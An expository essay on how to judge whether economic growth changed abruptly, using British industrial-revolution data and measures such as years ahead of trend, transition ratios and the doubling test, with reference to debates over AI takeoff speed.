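# Measuring discontinuity in economic growth: abrupt transitions and the choice of reference period

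## The question and the arithmetic of growth

A discontinuity in economic growth is a change too large or too fast to be a continuation of the earlier trend. Economists and historians argue most about the industrial revolution, the shift from farming and handicraft to mechanised, coal-fired production that began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century. They agree that industrial countries became far richer, but disagree about whether growth departed from its earlier trend at some date or continued an acceleration that had been under way for centuries.

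The two sides often use the same numbers. Broadberry, Campbell, Klein and colleagues (2015), in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, reconstructed yearly output for England until 1700 and for Britain from then on. Using that series, Broadberry (2016), in *The Characteristics of Modern Economic Growth Revisited*, described the early industrial revolution as revolutionary in quality but "not yet in a quantitative sense". Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted trends to the same series and placed a break after 1781, when the growth rate of total output more than triples.

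Researchers also disagree about the world data. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reviewed the available estimates of pre-modern growth and found almost no evidence that the modern rise in growth rates continued an older pattern. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, plotted world output against its doubling time in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) and found the industrial revolution almost perfectly on trend, though the group calls its analysis very crude.

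### What happened in Britain, and then elsewhere

Most British workers in 1700 were employed outside agriculture. By Broadberry's figures, about 39% worked in agriculture, 34% in industry and 27% in services. Output per person was roughly 1,560 dollars in 1990 prices, compared with 400 dollars for a society where nearly everyone lives at bare subsistence. Output per person in Holland was even higher.

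From the 1760s British inventors and manufacturers mechanised cotton spinning, found better ways to make iron, and improved the steam engine. Cotton became the symbol of the period. Mills processed raw cotton, which Britain did not grow, and merchants sold the cloth all over the world. Britons were already burning coal instead of wood for heat, but motion still came mostly from workers and animals, whose food took up land, and partly from wind and water. Steam engines turned the heat of coal into motion, so production came to depend much less on land. By 1851 agriculture employed under 24% of workers and industry about 46%, and output per person had nearly doubled since 1700, to about 3,000 dollars. Population also grew fast, but wages lagged and hardly rose in the later eighteenth century.

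Part of this transformation happened long before the factories came. The share of workers in agriculture fell by 19 percentage points between 1522 and 1700, and by 15 points between 1700 and 1851.

Other countries followed at different dates. Western Europe and North America took up British methods in the nineteenth century, and by the start of the twentieth the United States had the highest output per person. Japan grew slowly until after its 1868 change of regime. In China, output per person was lower in 1850 than in 1700. Growth still eventually reduced poverty greatly. According to a Hoover Institution essay, the vast majority of people in the early nineteenth century lived in what now counts as extreme poverty, and today fewer than one in ten do.

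### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic scales

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity increases in a year. Because each year's increase builds on the last, small differences in the rate become very large differences in the outcome. This makes it easier to think in doubling times, the number of years a quantity takes to double. The doubling time equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the yearly growth rate as a fraction. It is approximately 70 divided by the percentage rate.

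| Growth per year | Doubling time | Multiple after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | about 990 years | 1.07 |
| 0.6% | about 116 years | 1.8 |
| 2% | about 35 years | 7.2 |
| 3% | about 23 years | 19 |

These rates roughly span the historical range. A doubling time near 1,000 years is within the range people discuss for the world economy before 1500. The rates in the middle two rows are close to those of British total output before and after 1782. The last is close to the growth rate of the world economy in recent decades.

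Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, puts the growth of British output per person at 0.13% a year from 1086 to 1700 and 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870. The change is sharp as a ratio, since the second rate is almost four times the first and shortens the doubling time from over 500 years to about 145. But Broadberry calls the 0.48% rate "not particularly fast", which is also fair, since it would count as near-stagnation in a modern economy.

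An ordinary vertical axis can make steady growth look like a sudden takeoff. Each step upward adds the same amount, so an economy that grew at a constant 2% a year for five centuries would look flat for most of that time and then rise steeply, because an increase equal to half its final output would come in the last 35 years. The apparent takeoff would be near the right-hand edge wherever the graph stopped. On a logarithmic scale, each step upward multiplies by the same factor, so the distance from 1 to 2 equals the distance from 100 to 200. Growth at a constant percentage rate (exponential growth) then appears as a straight line, and a higher rate gives a steeper line.

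### Total output, output per person and productivity

Economists mean several things by "growth". Total output is everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for changes in prices. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP) for a country and gross world product for the world. Output per person is total output divided by the population. The growth rate of total output is close to the growth rate of output per person plus the growth rate of population.

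Total output can therefore grow for a long time while the average person gains nothing. In the trends that Crafts and Mills fitted, English total output grew by 0.60% a year from 1477, while output per person grew by only 0.03% a year until 1663. Compounded over those 186 years, the first rate triples total output, while the second raises output per person by about 6%. Almost all of the extra output went to feeding, clothing and housing more people.

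Total output can also grow faster in a period when output per person grows more slowly. Broadberry notes that output per person grew slightly more slowly in the first half of the nineteenth century than it did after the Black Death, the plague that reached England in 1348, or after the Civil War of the 1640s. The population was falling in both earlier periods but growing very rapidly in the nineteenth century, when total output grew much faster.

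Productivity is a third quantity, the output obtained from a given amount of labour, land and capital. The simplest model in Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, makes the difference plain. Output Y depends on productivity A, a fixed quantity of land Z, and labour L:

Y = A × Z^α × L^(1−α)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much land matters in production. Dividing both sides by L gives output per worker:

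Y/L = A × (Z/L)^α

Suppose a plague kills half the workers and leaves the land untouched. Land per worker doubles. If α is 0.4, output per worker rises by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 32%, although A has not changed. The gain disappears when the population recovers.

English history before 1600 fits this pattern, and Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero from 1250 to 1600. Real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose as plague cut the population and fell as the population recovered, until in 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. After that, population and wages began to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity grew about 2% per decade (0.2% a year) from 1600 to 1800 and 5% per decade (0.5% a year) from 1810 to 1860.

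Productivity accounts for a third of the acceleration in British growth during industrialisation, according to a breakdown by the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley that Broadberry reproduces. Between 1700 and 1760 total output grew by 0.70% a year, of which productivity contributed 0.20 percentage points and additional capital and labour the rest. Between 1831 and 1860 output grew by 2.50% a year, and productivity contributed 0.80 points. Growth therefore rose by 1.8 points, of which productivity contributed 0.6. Most of the increase came from more people working with more equipment. The break in productivity is thus much smaller than the break in total output, and Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth started two centuries earlier than the traditional date of around 1800.

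### A jump in level, a jump in rate, and acceleration

"Sudden change" is just as ambiguous. Steady growth follows the equation ln Y = a + g × t, where t is time, a sets the starting level and g is the growth rate. On a logarithmic graph, this is the straight line described above. A level jump raises a but not g, so the line shifts upward and keeps its slope. A rate jump raises g, so the line bends at a corner and is steeper from then on. In a steady acceleration, g keeps rising, so the line becomes a curve that gets steeper without a corner.

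All of these appear in Crafts and Mills's work on the British series. The Black Death was a level jump. Output per person settled 36% higher, but its trend growth was 0.03% a year both before and after the plague. Their simplest trend for total output has a rate jump after 1781, from 0.60% to 2.04% a year, which cuts the doubling time from 116 years to 34. The two kinds of jump can be hard to rank over a short span, but the effect of a rate jump keeps growing. After about 22 years, the additional growth since 1781 puts total output 36% above its earlier trend, and the gap continues to widen.

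Acceleration appears once they let the trend after 1781 curve. Growth of total output then climbs to a maximum of 2.27% a year in 1857 and declines afterwards. Their coefficients imply that this climb starts from roughly 1.35% in 1782, so growth still jumps at that point, but by about half as much as in the straight-line version, and the rest of the increase is spread over the next 75 years. The yearly figures are compatible both with growth tripling around 1782 and with growth doubling then and continuing to rise until 1857, though the curved trend, which implies the second pattern, fits them better.

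### Two views of the industrial revolution

On the phase transition view, the industrial revolution changed the process by which economies grow. Some barrier fell, or some new feedback between inventions began, and slow growth gave way to fast growth within a few generations. Earlier growth rates gave little hint of this change because a different process had produced them.

The continuous acceleration view holds that the same process governed economic growth from early farming until the twentieth century, and that growth rates rose throughout, though very unevenly, most likely because larger populations produced more new ideas. In this kind of growth, called hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the economy, so a century of extremely fast growth eventually occurs without any special event.

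People who forecast the effects of AI care which view is right because they use the past to judge how fast the economy could change again. On the first view, AI Impacts reasons that if the industrial revolution was a wild departure from trend, then particular inventions of the time probably caused it, and new technology can sometimes change the growth of the whole world economy by itself. AI might be another such technology. On the second view, growth could accelerate again without an exceptional technology. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who defends this view in the comments under Garfinkel's post, would put a significant probability on further acceleration during each doubling of output, which takes about 23 years at 3% growth.

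Garfinkel leans towards a phase transition, and concluded that there is less reason to expect an explosion in growth than people might suppose. But the two camps are closer than this suggests, because he accepts that if the growth rate has jumped twice in human history, with farming and with industry, a forecaster who knew nothing else should probably put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. In the same discussion, David Roodman, who built a statistical model of accelerating growth, pointed out that the economist Robin Hanson treats history as a series of separate growth eras and still arrived at a possible next era in which output doubles within days or weeks. A forecaster who believes in sudden breaks can therefore still expect explosive growth. The belief mostly changes what the forecaster should look for, since on the phase transition view a century of steady growth is weak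 evidence that the next decade will be steady too.

Deciding whether the industrial revolution or AI counts as a discontinuity in growth requires five choices. One must define a discontinuity, choose an output series, choose an earlier period for comparison (the reference period), assume a rule for growth before the transition (the trend model), and decide whether to treat the world as a single economy or to separate the regions where new techniques arose from those that adopted them later.

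## Deciding what counts as a discontinuity

Researchers have four main ways to judge how abrupt a change in growth was. They can count how many years of earlier progress arrived at once, compare the length of the transition with output's earlier doubling time, check whether a slow doubling came before a fast one, or ask whether the rules that govern growth changed. These measures can give different results for the same economy, for reasons that are easiest to see in an invented example.

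Suppose output grows by 0.1% a year for many centuries. In year 0 the growth rate begins to rise in a straight line. It reaches 2% in year 100 and stays there. Output doubles every 693 years before the rise and every 35 years after it. Growth averages 1.05% a year during the rise, so the natural logarithm of output goes up by 100 × 0.0105 = 1.05, and output multiplies by e^1.05, or about 2.9. (These calculations treat growth as compounding continuously, which changes the doubling times by less than a year.)

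### Years ahead of trend

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how early it came:

years ahead = (progress since the last observation ÷ earlier progress per year) − years elapsed

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new device now reaches 800. The 200-unit increase equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but only five years have passed, so the device is 95 years ahead of trend. For a quantity that grows by a constant percentage, "progress" means the increase in its logarithm. Because the formula subtracts the years that passed, progress that only catches up with the trend does not count. If nothing improves for a century and then the century's expected progress arrives at once, the result is zero.

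The arithmetic is simple once someone has chosen the earlier rate. The group's researchers assumed a straight line or constant percentage growth unless the data clearly followed another shape. They reconsidered the trend at every observation and calculated its rate from the first and last points of the stretch they judged relevant. They accepted a new, faster trend only after two jumps in a row. They needed at least two earlier observations to establish a trend.

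They called a jump of at least 10 years substantial and one of at least 100 years large. They also called a jump robust if they judged that it clearly departed from a well-established trend. They made this judgment case by case because the points in a sparse or noisy series often lie off any trend line.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applies this method to 38 technological trends. Twenty had at least one substantial jump, and 15 had at least one large jump. The researchers counted 88 substantial jumps but judged only 20 to be robust. Fourteen of those were also large, and they came from ten events. Nuclear weapons produced roughly 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable produced 2,085 years of progress in the speed of a short message. Some famous advances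 did much less. Penicillin, for example, did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of trend.

These frequencies are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked where they expected to find jumps. They asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched for pictures of graphs with abrupt changes. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound.

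The results also depend heavily on what the trend measures. The 16 trends for single features of products, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the six trends that came closer to a product's overall performance averaged 0.3. Total output would presumably be smoother still, since many products have to improve together before it jumps, but this is a guess. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes Katja Grace, one of the researchers, defining a discontinuity as something brought about by a particular technological advance, and a change in total output is harder to trace to one advance. AI Impacts says that it has not investigated the industrial revolution and has no considered view on it.

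### How the spacing of observations changes the result

Suppose historians have estimates of the invented economy's output for year 0 and year 100 but nothing in between. The logarithm of output rose by 1.05 over the century. At the old rate of 0.001 a year, that rise would have taken 1,050 years. It took only 100, so output ended up 950 years ahead of trend, far above the threshold for a large jump.

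With yearly data for the same economy and the same comparison rate, the fastest year of the rise adds about 0.02 to the logarithm. That is 20 years of progress at the comparison rate, so the economy ends the year 19 years ahead.

| Years between observations | Largest single step during the rise, in years ahead of the old trend |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 19 |
| 10 | about 180 |
| 25 | about 420 |
| 50 | about 710 |
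| 100 | 950 |

The hundred yearly steps add up to the same 950 years. More frequent observations divide the total into smaller steps, most of which fall below the threshold a researcher sets for a single step. In the yearly data, no step passes the 10-year threshold until growth exceeds 1.1%, around year 53.

The size of the discontinuity also depends on the dates of the observations. If the estimates are for years −50, 50 and 150, the first century is about 240 years ahead of the old trend and the second about 1,660. If they are for years 0, 100 and 200, the century after the transition is 1,900 years ahead, twice as far as the transition, although growth has stopped changing. A researcher who waits for two jumps before accepting a new trend would count both centuries as large jumps. The measure picks up fast growth as well as changes in growth, and the two can be distinguished only by updating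 the trend.

Both effects appear in the technological data. For book production in Western Europe between 600 and 1800, AI Impacts had one observation every 50 or 100 years and found five substantial jumps, four of them large. A noisy series with such wide gaps will sometimes be a century ahead of trend by chance. The change after the printing press arrived was arguably in the growth rate, since the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. In land speed records, by contrast, progress rose from 1.8 miles per hour a year to 164 around the time of the first jet-propelled car. But the records came so close together that none was even ten years ahead of a straight-line trend across all of them.

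Estimates of output before modern times are often centuries apart, so the measure will easily show large jumps in them. Slow growth makes this worse, because at 0.1% a year a century of progress is only about 10% more output, and an estimate of medieval output could easily be wrong by that much. At 2% a year, a century of progress is a sevenfold increase. A threshold of 100 years is therefore far easier to pass when earlier growth was slow than when it was fast. If earlier growth was zero, as Bouscasse and colleagues estimate for English productivity before 1600, the formula divides by zero.

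### The length of the transition

Another approach compares how long the change took with how slowly the economy used to move:

transition ratio = length of the transition ÷ earlier doubling time

In an essay for an AI progress contest held by the forecasting platform Metaculus, Ege Erdil compared the length of past economic transitions with the doubling time of output before each one. He used Robin Hanson's estimates of world output, which Hanson divides into growth modes, eras of roughly constant exponential growth. The transition from farming to industry took about 200 years, about a fifth of the previous doubling time of roughly 1,000 years. The earlier transition from foraging to farming took about 1,000 years, about a hundredth of the previous doubling time of roughly 100,000 years. Erdil concluded that transitions can be surprisingly fast for people used to the old pace, and that signs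 of one might appear less than half a doubling time in advance.

In the invented economy the ratio is 100 ÷ 693, or about a seventh. By this standard its transition is somewhat more abrupt than the industrial revolution and much less abrupt than the arrival of farming.

The ratio needs less data than the years-ahead measure, since a researcher can estimate a doubling time from a few observations centuries apart, but the results are rough. Erdil allows for the doubling times being off by a factor of two in either direction, which by itself puts the industrial ratio anywhere between a tenth and two fifths. He also notes that the foraging era may have begun around 200,000 BC rather than 2 million BC. Its doubling time would then be about 10,000 years, and the ratio for the farming transition would rise from a hundredth to a tenth. This uncertainty matters a lot because there are only two past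 transitions to compare.

The start and end of a transition are also hard to date. In Crafts and Mills's curved trend for British output, growth jumps in 1782 and keeps climbing until 1857. One could call the transition instantaneous or 75 years long. Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of productivity growth to 1600 and its acceleration to around 1810, which suggests a transition of two centuries.

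The ratio also does not measure the size of the change. If growth in the invented economy had risen from 0.1% to only 0.2% over the same 100 years, the ratio would still be a seventh, even though output would then take 347 years to double. The ratio is informative only if we already know that the new growth rate is far above the old one.

### The doubling test

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a test that does not require dating the transition. He wanted to define precisely a slow AI takeoff, in which AI's effects on the economy build up over years. In a slow takeoff, he wrote, world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. He added that the same should hold for other lengths, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) extended the test to every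 length n, checking whether output that doubles in n years has already doubled in 4n years or less.

The doubling in 4n years has to be complete before the n-year doubling *begins*. Daniel Kokotajlo states the test this way in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, and AI Impacts applied it this way. If the slower doubling only had to be complete by the time the faster one ended, every growing economy would pass. The 4n years that end on the same day as an n-year doubling contain that doubling, so output has at least doubled over them too, unless it fell earlier in the interval.

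In symbols, let Y(t) be output at time t, and let s be the time at which the first n-year doubling begins. The economy passes the test for n if, at some time T no later than s,

Y(T) ≥ 2 × Y(T − 4n)

For the invented economy, the natural choice of n is 35 years, the new doubling time. The first 140-year doubling of output runs from around year −64 to around year 76, and the first 35-year doubling begins around year 92. The slower doubling ends about 15 years before the faster one starts, so the change counts as gradual under this test. If growth had taken less than about 72 years to rise, instead of 100, the change would have counted as a discontinuity.

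However, the result depends on the pair of periods. The first 50-year doubling begins around year 43, but output does not complete a 200-year doubling until around year 72. The economy therefore fails for n = 50, and for every n from about 38 to 173. Its growth departs abruptly from the old rate, even though there is ample warning of the final rate. To pass at every length, the economy would have to get from 693-year doublings to 35-year doublings in steps of no more than a factor of four. This requires at least two complete doublings in between, which would quadruple output, but output less than triples during the rise.

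The world economy has a similar pattern, in that AI Impacts checked every length and found apparent failures only before 3000 BC.

A factor of four allows a lot of acceleration. If the growth rate rises in proportion to output, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the economy passes at every length. If the growth rate rises with the square of output, each doubling takes a quarter as long, and the economy still just passes, failing only if acceleration is faster than this.

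The test needs a series long enough to contain complete doublings, with observations close enough together to date them. It gives no weight to changes smaller than a doubling. It can also fail an economy in which nothing changed abruptly. In the comments under *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano worked out a case in which AI can fully replace human workers and its output triples every year. The same arithmetic applies to any new source of output. Suppose the old source produces 1 unit a year. Total output first doubles within a year when the new source grows from 1 unit to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before it reached 1 unit, the new source produced 1/81 of a unit. The total almost doubled over those four years, so the economy passes if the old source also grew slightly.

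If the new source quadruples every year instead, the total first doubles within a year when it rises from 1.5 to 3. The total grows by only 50% over the four years before that, so the economy fails the test. The new source grows at a constant rate throughout, and only its share of the total changes.

### A change in the rules of growth

The other measures describe the path of output, while the dispute between the phase transition view and the continuous acceleration view is about what produced that path. A simple rule for growth is

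g = a × Y^b

where g is the growth rate, Y is output, and a and b are constants. Growth is exponential if b = 0 and hyperbolic if b = 1. The rules change if a or b changes, or if an equation of another form takes over.

An economy with b = 1 that starts with output of 1 and growth of 0.1% a year takes 950 years to reach 2% growth, at which point output is 20. Output triples in the last 100 of those years. Although the growth rule never changes, that century's growth is about 1,000 years ahead of the original 0.1% trend, slightly more than in the century of transition in the invented economy.

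No single pair of constants would fit the invented economy. Output grew for centuries before year 0 while the growth rate stayed constant. The growth rate then rose twentyfold while output nearly tripled, and after year 100 the growth rate was constant again. The years-ahead measure gives almost the same result for these two economies because it compares both with constant growth.

The number of discontinuities in warship size depends on the assumed trend. Assuming straight-line or exponential progress, AI Impacts found eleven substantial jumps in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest sailing warships and their successors between 1637 and 1876, and six in their displacement. It found none when it assumed a hyperbolic trend. The SS *Great Eastern*, an enormous civilian ship, was around 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

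This does not prove that shipbuilding followed a hyperbolic rule, because someone who chooses a curve after seeing the data can make almost any jump disappear. A convincing case needs enough data from before the transition to estimate the earlier rule, and preferably some evidence about causes. Garfinkel looked for such evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* From what he calls shallow reading on the history of agriculture, he concluded that the model of continuous acceleration probably overstates how much innovation drove growth before modern times. If he is right, a hyperbolic curve could fit the early data even though the model behind it misstates why output grew.

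Statistical tests for a break help when the data are good, but they too must assume a form for the rule on each side of the break. A new rule may also have hardly any effect on total output at first, so the change may be centuries old by the time it is visible in total output. Erdil points out that industry was not growing especially fast in 1400 compared with the rest of the economy, so its dominance in the next era would have been hard to predict.

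### Why the verdicts differ

Two real cases from Crafts and Mills's trends can be compared with the invented one. The first is the jump in the growth rate of British total output after 1781, in the simplest straight-line version of the trend. The second is the jump in the level of English output per person after the Black Death.

| Case | Years ahead of the old trend | Transition ratio | Doubling test |
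|---|---|---|---|
| Invented economy, years 0 to 100 | 950 | about 1/7 | passes for 35 and 140 years, fails for 50 and 200 |
| British total output, 1781 to 1870 | about 210 | 0 | passes at every length |
| English output per person after the Black Death | about 1,000 | none, since the growth rate did not change | passes at every length |

By the first measure, the plague was a far greater discontinuity than the industrial revolution. At a trend of 0.03% a year, a 36% gain equals about a thousand years of growth, even though it happened only once and left growth as slow as before. By the transition ratio, the British jump of 1781 was as abrupt as possible, because it took no time. The doubling test cannot classify that jump as a discontinuity, however sudden it was, because the doubling time of output fell from 116 years to 34, less than a fourfold change.

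Each result is a reasonable answer to a different question. The number of years ahead measures how badly a forecaster's simple extrapolation would have failed by the next observation. The transition ratio shows whether people and institutions had long to adjust from the old pace of growth to the new one. The doubling test shows whether the economy grew fairly fast for a period before it began to grow very fast, which matters to anyone who hopes to see the change coming and prepare.

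These results can narrow the possibilities, but none of them settles whether the rules changed. A path well ahead of an exponential trend is evidence against a constant growth rate, but it fits a hyperbolic rule. Failing the doubling test is stronger evidence because it counts against every rule of the form above with b no greater than 2. The invented economy fails the test at some lengths, so a researcher with good data could tell that ordinary hyperbolic growth did not produce it. The British jump passes at every length, so the test cannot distinguish a sudden change of rules in 1781 from rapid growth under the old ones.

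All of these measures also depend on output being the right thing to measure. Kokotajlo argues that it can lag far behind the changes that matter most. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output still appeared to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not really pick up until around 1850. A researcher who looked only at output would have found no discontinuity in 1700, although Kokotajlo thinks it was already fairly clear by then which part of the world would dominate the rest.

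## Choosing the output series and checking how it was built

Researchers who use output to measure growth must also choose whose estimates to use. No official added up the output of Britain in 1760 or of the world in 400 BC, so historians reconstruct such totals from tax receipts, farm accounts, trade records and censuses, and fill the gaps with assumptions. Those assumptions can make growth look sudden or smooth before anyone tests for a break.

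### The revision of British industrial growth

The first modern estimates supported the view that the industrial revolution was sudden. The German economist Walther Hoffmann published a yearly index of British industrial output in 1955, and Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole followed in 1962 with estimates for the whole economy. According to Komlos (2003), in *The Industrial Revolution as the Escape from the Malthusian Trap*, these estimates put industrial growth at well over 3% a year for the last decades of the eighteenth century.

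Hoffmann had figures only for industries that produced 56% of industrial output, so he raised all their weights in the same proportion to represent the whole of industry. This skewed his result towards faster growth, because the industries he had included cotton and iron, which grew much faster than the rest. Broadberry and van Leeuwen (2010), in *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, point out that his method in effect doubled the weights of cotton and iron. Harley (1982), in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, was surprised that Hoffmann knew weights were important but never investigated how his own choice affected the result.

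Deane and Cole made other questionable assumptions. For the eighteenth century, they assumed that commerce grew at the same rate as industry, so any error in industrial growth entered their total twice. They also assumed that grain consumption per person stayed constant, although incomes and prices were changing. According to their critics, they mistook export booms for signs of technical progress at home, when the booms came from wars and population growth in the colonies.

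Harley built new indices of industrial production and found that growth in the decades around 1800 was about a third slower than previously estimated. He concluded that industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century was nearly twice as high as historians had assumed. According to *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, estimates of the size of the economy in the mid-nineteenth century have hardly changed since Deane and Cole. If the economy grew more slowly to the same size, it must have started from a higher level.

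Crafts likewise concluded in *British Economic Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (1985) that growth from the 1780s to the 1820s was considerably slower than people had thought. Crafts, Leybourne and Mills constructed another industrial index in *Trends and Cycles in British Industrial Production, 1700–1913* (1989) and used a statistical model to separate its trend from its cycles. Like Harley, they scaled up only the industries other than cotton and iron to represent the missing ones. Crafts and Harley restated the whole position in *Output growth and the British industrial revolution* (1992), and economic historians now call it the Crafts-Harley view.

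The revisers did not always agree. Their estimates of annual industrial growth between 1770 and 1815 were 1.5–1.7% in 1982, about 2.15% in 1985, 1.4% in 1989 and 1.5% in 1992.

### How the weight of cotton and iron changes the result

An index of industrial output is a weighted average. With only two sectors it is

I = w × F + (1 − w) × S

where F is the output of the fast sector relative to its starting level, S is the same for the slow sector, and w is the fast sector's share of output at the start.

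Suppose cotton and iron produce 12% of industrial output in year 0 and their output grows by 6% a year, while the output of all other industries grows by 1%. After 40 years, the output of cotton and iron has multiplied by 10.3 and that of the other industries by 1.49. With the correct weight of 12% for cotton and iron, total industrial output has multiplied by 0.12 × 10.3 + 0.88 × 1.49, or about 2.54, which is growth of 2.4% a year.

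Now suppose a historian has figures for only 56% of industry, covering cotton and iron (12%) and other industries (44%). If he scales everything up in proportion, as Hoffmann did, the weight of cotton and iron becomes 12/56, or 21%. The index then grows by a factor of 3.37, or 3.1% a year. He has in effect assumed that the missing industries grew as fast as the average of those he has figures for, including cotton and iron.

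The choice of prices also matters. Mechanisation made cotton cheaper, so it counts for more at 1770s prices than at 1840s prices. If the relative price of cotton and iron falls to a third over the 40 years, and the historian values both years' output at the final prices, the starting weight of the fast sector drops to 4%.

| How the historian builds the index | Starting weight of cotton and iron | Output in year 40 (year 0 = 1) | Growth per year |
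|---|---|---|---|
| Scales up every industry with figures | 21% | 3.37 | 3.1% |
| Scales up only the other industries | 12% | 2.54 | 2.4% |
| Does the same, at year-40 prices | 4% | 1.87 | 1.6% |

Both sets of prices are valid. Early prices measure what the new output would have been worth to people at the start, and late prices measure what it was worth at the end. But using one year's weights long after they have become outdated distorts an index. Harley found an example in Deane and Cole's textile index, which seems to use weights from 1801. By 1841 cotton accounted for about three quarters of that index but only about 40% of the income that textiles generated.

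The weights also affect how large a break appears to be. Suppose every industry in the example grew by 1% a year before year 0. At the original prices, the correct index shows industrial growth rising at once from 1% to 1.6%, while the index with Hoffmann's error shows it rising to 2.1%. Growth then keeps rising, to 3.4% and 4.3% respectively by year 40, because cotton and iron become a larger part of the total. If output in year 40 is set at 100, the starting level is 39 on the correct index and 30 on the one with the error.

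### The revised growth rates

Broadberry and van Leeuwen produced the first yearly estimates of British output for the whole of 1700–1870 and listed their growth rates beside those of Crafts and Harley. In the table, "1992" marks the Crafts-Harley growth rates and "2010" marks those of Broadberry and van Leeuwen, all in percent per year.

| Period | Industry, 1992 | Industry, 2010 | Total output, 1992 | Total output, 2010 | Output per person, 2010 |
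|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 1760–1780 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 1780–1801 | 1.96 | 2.18 | 1.38 | 1.54 | 0.56 |
| 1801–1830 | 2.78 | 2.59 | 1.90 | 1.69 | 0.25 |
| 1830–1870 | 3.06 | 3.01 | not given | 2.40 | 1.22 |

Industrial growth rises in every period in both sets of estimates. Broadberry and van Leeuwen describe it as accelerating from around 1740 to 1840 and then tapering off. The best case for a take-off within a single generation is around 1780, when the growth of total output roughly doubles.

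The size of that jump depends partly on how farm output is estimated. Crafts and Harley estimate that agricultural output grew by 0.13% a year in 1760–1780, while Broadberry and van Leeuwen estimate 0.74%. Crafts inferred farm output growth from incomes and food prices, using assumptions about how much more people eat when they become richer or food becomes cheaper. Broadberry and van Leeuwen instead estimated acreages, crop yields and animal numbers, largely from farm accounts and inventories of dead farmers' property.

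In Broadberry and van Leeuwen's figures, total output grows 1.9 times as fast in 1780–1801 as in 1760–1780. If the Crafts-Harley farm figures are used in their index for both periods and nothing else changes, growth rises from 0.65% to 1.43%, a factor of 2.2. Part of the apparent industrial take-off in the 1992 figures therefore comes from a slump in estimated farm output just before it, which does not appear in the later estimates.

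### Objections to the slower growth rates

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson, in *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1992), argued that the revisers had left out much of the change. The indices omitted glass, pottery, chemicals, metalworking and distilling, which had all seen important innovations, as well as major changes in transport, finance and the law. New firms were often small and left few records, and counts of output missed improvements in quality. Berg and Hudson expected these errors to bias estimated growth downward rather than cancel out.

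The two-sector example shows how much this could matter. If the uncounted 44% of industry grew by 2% a year instead of 1%, total industrial growth would be 2.7% instead of 2.4%. Total growth would reach Hoffmann's 3.1% only if the uncounted industries also grew by 3.1%, three times as fast as the counted industries outside cotton and iron. So the critics could be right that growth was faster than Crafts and Harley thought, even if it was slower than the old estimates.

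Services have since become easier to check because Broadberry and van Leeuwen replaced the earlier assumptions about commerce with yearly figures for transport, distribution and finance. They estimate that services grew by 1.07% a year in 1700–1830, almost identical to the Crafts-Harley figure of 1.05%. This is evidence that the earlier estimates did not miss a large boom in commerce, though Broadberry and van Leeuwen still assumed that domestic service grew in line with population.

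Errors about quality can also make growth look faster than it was. Harley pointed out that muslin, a fine cotton cloth, took four times as long to weave as plain calico and seems to have cost about four times as much. One well-known estimate of technical progress appears to have overstated cotton's productivity growth by comparing a fancy cloth that sold for 70 or 80 shillings in the 1780s with ordinary calico that sold for 5 shillings in the 1850s.

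Berg and Hudson also doubted that growth in national output was a good way to identify an industrial revolution. Crafts had examined industrial output in seven European countries and found a prolonged rise in trend growth only in Britain and Hungary. Since Germany and Russia had clearly industrialised rapidly, either the estimates were poor or an economy could be transformed without a visible break in its growth rate. Within Britain, national totals average Lancashire with counties that hardly industrialised. They also don't show the growing use of women's and children's labour. Komlos cites an estimate that the modern sector employed fewer than 20% of workers even in 1841, so total output would mostly have reflected the rest of the economy.

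Peter Temin, in *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (1997), used trade to test whether technical progress was confined to a few industries. If only cotton and iron had improved, Britain should have specialised in them and imported other manufactures. But it exported hundreds of thousands of pounds' worth of goods such as pottery, silverware, soap and stationery. Temin inferred that many industries had become more productive.

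Harley and Crafts replied with a simulation of trade between Britain and the rest of the world. Britain's population was growing fast and its farmland was limited, so it needed to import more food. Cotton exports could not pay for all of it, because foreigners would buy much more cloth only if the price fell sharply. Britain therefore had to export other goods too, and foreigners bought them because foreign versions were imperfect substitutes. In the simulation, exports of miscellaneous manufactures grew by a factor of 2.3 between 1770 and 1841 without any technical progress in those industries, compared with a historical factor of about 2.1. When Harley and Crafts removed the limit on farmland, these exports rose by only a fifth.

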